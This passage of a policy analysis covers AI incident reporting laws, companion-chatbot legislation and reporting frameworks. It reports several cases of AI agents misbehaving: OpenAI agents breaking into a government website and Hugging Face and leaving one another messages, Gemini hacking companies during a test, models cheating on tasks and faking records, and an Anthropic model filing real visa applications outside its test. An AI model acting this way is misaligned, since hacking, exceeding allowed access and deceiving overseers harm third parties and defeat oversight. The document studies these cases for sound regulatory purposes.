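Where companies have no duty to report an incident, they decide whom to tell. When one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only did so when a newspaper asked. Fischer and Presta, who describe both cases, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition of a critical safety incident.

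### Seven proposed repairs

GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, published the policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. The brief makes seven recommendations, and the right-hand column shows how each one applies to the Hugging Face case.

| Recommendation | The gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another in May, before they had attacked Hugging Face |
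| Cover training, testing and internal use | The main model was unreleased, and the agents were taking an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry but limited its period and questions |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI cleared the first message board when it rebuilt a server |
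| Try out a safe harbour for early, candid reports | A frank account can help people who sue the company |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Nobody independent has confirmed that OpenAI's changes work |

Extending the rules to testing and internal use is probably the most important of these. The others would have achieved little in July if OpenAI could still argue that the law did not cover an unreleased model. Rules on keeping data should be the easiest to agree on, because a developer can store logs without revealing them.

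Independent investigations would be much harder to organise. Somebody would have to decide which cases are serious enough, pay for the work and find qualified people, who are already scarce. Few states could do this alone. A safe harbour also needs careful limits after an event like this one, because Hugging Face was a victim and may want compensation.

### The case for narrow triggers

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope of SB 53, telling Mission Local that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

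There are good reasons for caution about what must be reported. AI agents often misbehave in small ways. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A company running thousands of agents could produce more near misses in a week than a state office could review in a year. Detailed reports could also help hackers or competitors if they leaked, and California's legislators cited the risk to public safety as a reason for keeping them confidential.

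Companies also need to know in advance what they have to report, especially when they face a $1 million fine. That requires clear triggers, and a narrow trigger can be very unclear. For example, lawyers can argue at length about whether the Hugging Face agents "deceived" OpenAI. They would have much less to argue about if the law required a report whenever an agent entered another organisation's computers without permission.

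Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice about a wide range of events and a detailed account of only a few. Many events could wait for a periodic report, so that engineers can deal with the problem first. Regulators could adjust the list of reportable events, because a type of failure that is alarming today may teach them little once they understand it.

This answers much of the objection about overload, but near misses would still be difficult. In their key practices, the federal agencies tell companies to score the severity of incidents and near misses, but leave a common scoring system to future work. Without one, a cautious company might report every blocked attempt to open a forbidden file, while another might dismiss an escape route to the internet as trivial.

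If a reporting duty begins when a developer discovers an incident, the developer can reduce its reports by monitoring less, whether the duty's trigger is narrow or broad. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on the test that led to the break-in, and the reporting rules would not have required it to.

### Whether federal law could replace the state laws

All three state laws already let a developer comply by following a federal standard that state officials have accepted as roughly equivalent or stricter. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it.

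So far, little federal law overrides state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal state laws. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Another executive order, in June 2026, set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents break out of containment.

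Some states have also limited their cities' power to regulate AI. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. Illinois goes further and reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This could prevent Chicago from copying New York City's audit law for hiring software.

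Some critics of state laws want Congress to act instead. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California who opposed an earlier state bill with mandatory audits, told Mission Local that federal regulation would be better. The White House accord also leaves open the possibility that its commitments become law. Its four layers include an outside audit but no duty to report incidents to the government. If Congress enacted the commitments unchanged and overrode the state laws, developers across the country would need auditors, but they would no longer have to tell California, New York or Illinois about a critical safety incident.

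## How can policymakers use this evidence before the rules are settled?

A health ministry needs much less evidence to warn hospitals about an AI product than to take it off the market. It can withdraw a mistaken warning the next day, but a mistaken ban may deprive patients of something useful and take years to undo in court. Incident records and audits can therefore be good enough to justify a warning even when they are much too weak to justify a ban.

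### Matching evidence to the task

The table covers seven things policymakers may want to do with evidence about AI harms.

| Task | Evidence that is enough | What would be an overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a new harm | One incident, traced to a source that establishes the harm and AI's part in it | Assuming that the harm is common |
| Choosing priorities | Checked records, together with figures on use, severity and complaints | Ranking harms or companies by their number of database entries |
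| Ordering a targeted audit | Several similar incidents, or a serious one that outsiders can't explain | Treating the order as a finding of fault |
| Setting a reporting threshold | Past incidents and near misses on which to try out the wording | Using news-based counts to predict how many reports will arrive |
| Writing a technical standard | Causes that investigators have established, and tests that others have repeated | Prescribing a remedy on the basis of news stories |
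| Setting terms for public purchases | Known failures of similar products, and an audit of the version on offer | Rejecting a supplier for having more incidents, or accepting one audit as proof of safety |
| Enforcing existing law | Logs, documents and testimony about the particular case | Offering a database entry as proof |

Governments can often act fastest through purchasing, because they can change their own contracts without a new law. A public hospital choosing note-taking software could start from the Australian case in which such a tool reportedly added a false claim of drug use. It could have doctors compare the software's notes with recordings of appointments, and require the supplier to report errors, keep logs and announce any change of model. One incident is enough to justify these measures, but not to exclude the company behind the Australian tool, since its rivals may make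 the same mistake more often.

An incident can also make an audit cheaper by showing auditors where to look. Several police officers have used Flock's licence-plate readers to follow partners and former partners, so an audit of a police department could start with officers' searches rather than the accuracy of the cameras. Auditors could check whether each search in a sample matches a real case, and find out whether anyone at the department reads the search log.

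Legislators can test a draft reporting threshold on past incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face met California's definition of a critical safety incident. If lawyers apply a draft to 20 known incidents and can't agree on five of them, the wording needs work.

### From chatbot deaths to state laws

American states have already responded to incidents with binding rules in one area, companion chatbots. California defines these as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Some, such as those on Character.AI, play invented characters, but a general assistant like ChatGPT can qualify too.

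In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III of Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In December the mother of a 17-year-old Texan with autism also sued. Chatbots had reportedly brought up self-harm with him and suggested that murder could be an acceptable response to his parents' rules.

California's legislators learned of these cases from the press, the courts and the families. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the state's first companion-chatbot bill, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), took its examples from the Washington Post, the Associated Press and the New York Times, not from an incident database. Garcia testified at several hearings, according to the Office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author.

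Testing played a smaller part. The committee quoted an August 2024 OpenAI report that described people using language with GPT-4o that might indicate an emotional bond. OpenAI thought these examples seemed benign but wanted more research. The report was a useful early signal two months before Garcia's lawsuit, but the quoted passage did not cover how the model would answer a teenager in crisis.

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on October 13, 2025, less than a year after Garcia sued. Under the law, companies must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. An early draft also required regular third-party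 audits, but the final law does not.

California adopted a stricter law after more deaths. In April 2025, 16-year-old Adam Raine of California died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It limits minors' time with chatbots and requires companies to write safety plans and alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

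MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists 11 states that had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Two of them, Oregon and Washington, passed theirs in March, and both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

### Did the evidence justify the rules?

The best evidence in these cases is the conversation logs. In the excerpt that the Senate committee quoted, Setzer told the chatbot he thought about killing himself. It told him not to talk like that but did not refer him to anyone who could help. Families and their lawyers may have chosen which passages to release, so the full logs could contain referrals that the excerpt leaves out. Even the full logs could not show whether he would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently.

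Even so, a few such conversations are enough to justify requiring a crisis referral, because the requirement imposes little burden and would make sense even if chatbots seldom contributed to a suicide.

By 2026, legislators had a longer list of incidents and more research. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a June draft of the bill, lists eight cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence by a teenager or young adult. Many of the details come from lawsuits, and for two of the deaths the committee cited a press release from groups suing OpenAI. The list includes both Character.AI and ChatGPT, which is good evidence that the problem was not confined to one company.

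The committee also cited a Stanford study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The study found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people's did. Unlike individual tragedies, this finding shows that the tendency is widespread rather than a reaction to one troubled user. But the study did not measure how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers.

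None of this evidence shows how many people chatbots have harmed. In a letter to AI companies, 42 state attorneys general described disturbing conversations with children as widespread, but the parents' reports they listed show the range of the problem rather than how common it is. About half of teenagers said they used companion chatbots, 11 percent of them daily, so many children are exposed. OpenAI's data suggested that around 560,000 of its weekly users might show signs of psychosis or mania, but some of them probably had symptoms before they used ChatGPT.

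The evidence for time limits is weaker than the evidence for crisis referrals. The June draft set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours per day, which only a parent could change. Several of the young people had talked to chatbots for months, so heavy use is a reasonable concern. But the cases don't show that the danger rises after an hour, or that a lonely teenager who reaches the limit won't open another app. In one of the eight cases, a 23-year-old talked to ChatGPT for four hours before his death, and limits for minors would not have covered him.

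States also require reminders at different intervals, with some requiring one every three hours for minors and others every hour, according to MultiState. Researchers could compare the results if the states collected the same information. Until then, a legislature that copies either interval is relying more on another state's choice than on evidence that the interval works.

In 2025 California legislators also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it. Deciding which products were "foreseeably capable" would have required systematic tests of each one, because a few deaths linked to two companies could not have established what other companies' chatbots were capable of.

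Business groups also objected to the 2026 bill. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its requirements overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network argued that they would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. These objections are stronger against detailed design rules than against crisis referrals. OpenAI supported the final law.

Attorneys general could act without waiting for any of these laws. Their letter described sycophantic and delusional answers as "dark patterns", an existing term for designs that undermine a user's ability to choose. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI after learning that the suspect in a campus shooting had exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT. Because investigators can obtain the full logs, an incident report can reasonably prompt an investigation even if the report couldn't prove the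 case.

California is using the law to obtain the audits it lacked when it wrote the rules. The June draft required an independent audit of each company every year, starting 180 days after the attorney general wrote regulations for the audits. From 2028, the attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The draft kept individual audits confidential but let the attorney general share them with researchers who agreed to protect them.

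Auditors should test long conversations as well as single questions, because many of the known cases developed over weeks or months. They should also check what companies do with their own warnings. OpenAI's systems had flagged posts about gun violence by an 18-year-old who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company had banned her account eight months before the killings but had not alerted the Canadian police.

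### A common form for incident reports

California's legislators pieced together their cases from lawsuits and newspapers in several places. A shared format for reporting incidents would make such work easier. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposal for one, which governments can use for mandatory or voluntary reports.

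The OECD paper "Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents" proposes 29 criteria for reporting incidents, only seven of them mandatory. The criteria were drawn up from a list of 88 candidates from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, its portal on product recalls and its system for classifying AI. The framework includes the ten candidates that appeared in at least three of the four sources, plus 19 others judged essential.

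| Group | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system in an unintended or wrongful way |
| People and planet | – | Who was affected; effects on human rights; relevant OECD principles |
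| Economic context | – | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data | – | Whether the training data played a part |
| Model | – | Whether the model played a part; usage rights; interaction with other AI systems |
| Task | – | What the system does; how independently it acts |
| Other | – | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

The short list of mandatory fields lets ordinary people report incidents. A parent who finds disturbing messages on a child's phone can describe them and attach screenshots, but probably doesn't know which version of the model generated them. If the form required an answer, the parent might give up.

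A report can be complete without the date, the country or the name of the product. Officials would then struggle to tell whether two reports describe the same event, or whether a company has already fixed the fault. Perset and colleagues allow each scheme to make more questions mandatory, so a government could require companies to give the product version and date while leaving both optional for the public.

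People will also answer the same question differently. One question on the form is whether the AI was a direct cause, a contributing factor or something else, such as a failure to act. A bereaved family might choose "direct cause" and the company might choose "human error". The framework can make such disagreements easier to see, but somebody still has to investigate them.

Two optional questions, on how to reproduce the incident and how widely the product is deployed, could be especially useful. Auditors could repeat the steps on the next version of the product. The breadth of deployment, from a pilot project to use across several countries, would give a very rough idea of exposure, though far too rough to calculate a rate.

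Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a format before they set up their own systems, because aligning them afterwards would be expensive. Their argument is convincing for basic facts such as dates and product names. But countries have good reasons to differ on which incidents companies must report, and the framework leaves that to them. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit reports to AIM in this format, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, both of which would make AIM less dependent on the news.

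### What the American government is collecting

The United States is working on both guidance and a reporting channel. On May 14, 2026, the standards institute NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere to discuss how to manage AI incidents. It published the findings as Internal Report 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes updating its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, helping developers prepare, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

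That last task matters for companion chatbots because one company may build the model while another designs the character and deals with the user. After a death, each could say the other should have noticed the danger.

However, NIST's plans may not cover every kind of harm. Its workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe one line of work on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. Hiring software that rejects older applicants doesn't fit easily into either line of work.

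The White House is separately setting up a way for AI companies to report incidents to federal officials. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process, Hoefer reports. The task force also said that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

Such a channel could collect cases like a recent one that Anthropic itself reported. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

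No single visa application did much harm, so a record limited to serious injuries would leave the case out. But another company could learn from the case that an agent may respond to a broken test site by looking for the real site. The report would help most if officials passed that lesson on quickly, whether or not they named Anthropic.

### Incidents outside the largest developers

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), an October memo on New York's RAISE Act, argues that reporting channels built for the largest developers will miss many other systems. Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for AI agents, and they want the state to consider how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where people use it.

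Matias and Zhang's most worrying example comes from the University of Toronto, where researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a self-spreading program, which adapted its strategy from one device to the next. The developer of a publicly available model has little chance of noticing such an attack. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including companies that build products on other firms' models.

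They also argue that the state needs independent reporting because the law gives some companies a reason to avoid it. Their proposals include making reports easier to file, setting standards for incident reports and later analysis, and documenting conflicts of interest. They warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. The faked records in the Hugging Face case support this warning.

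The chatbot laws suggest that part of this proposal is practical. California defines a companion chatbot by what the product does, so a small company using another company's model can be covered. Defining products by use also causes disputes over borderline cases. For example, the state had to exclude customer-service bots and video game characters.

Reporting across the supply chain would be harder to enforce. Someone who releases a worm won't report it, and a small business may not know which model its software uses, so victims, security firms and hosting companies would have to supply much of the information. Several of them would often report the same event, so the OECD's optional questions about dates and versions would become more important.

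### Do early records help or delay binding rules?

Supporters of early reporting expect it to improve the laws that follow. Hoefer argues that a shared record would give evaluators real behaviour to test for, help standards bodies and insurers learn which precautions work, and help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. California's experience partly supports this, since legislators knew more in 2026 than in 2025 and went back to the audits they had dropped.

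The opposite worry is that voluntary schemes give governments a reason to put off binding ones. A company can answer a proposed law by pointing to the reports it already files, even if it chooses which incidents to include. People harmed in the meantime gain no right to information or compensation, and they can't compel a company to follow voluntary advice. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the voluntary guidance issued in October by NIST and two security agencies for leaving victims dangerously exposed.

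The chatbot case doesn't support the strongest form of this worry, since California passed a law within a year of the first widely reported lawsuit. But voluntary reporting had little to do with that. The pressure came from grieving parents, journalists and chat logs, and there may be no such pressure after an incident with no identifiable victim. A government can limit the risk by giving a voluntary scheme an end date and publishing which companies take part. If few do, as happened with the American railways' confidential reporting system, legislators would have evidence that mandatory reporting is necessary.

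Dramatic incidents can also draw attention away from slow harms. The deaths of teenagers led to laws in many states, while software that slightly lowers thousands of people's credit scores may never produce a case that a legislator can cite. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers and deployers may be unable to detect such harms.

Attention to a dramatic harm sometimes helps policymakers address slower ones. The June draft of Adam's Law also covered excessive flattery, pressure to keep chatting and the sale of children's data, all of which can do harm without causing a death. In 2026, California's legislators passed a separate bill that would stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). It still needed the governor's signature in mid-September.

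To find slow harms that no dramatic case has drawn attention to, a regulator could reserve part of its audit budget for systems with no recorded incidents. It could choose these systems by how many people they affect and how hard it would be for those people to notice a mistake. Credit scoring, benefits decisions and job application screening would be sensible places to start.
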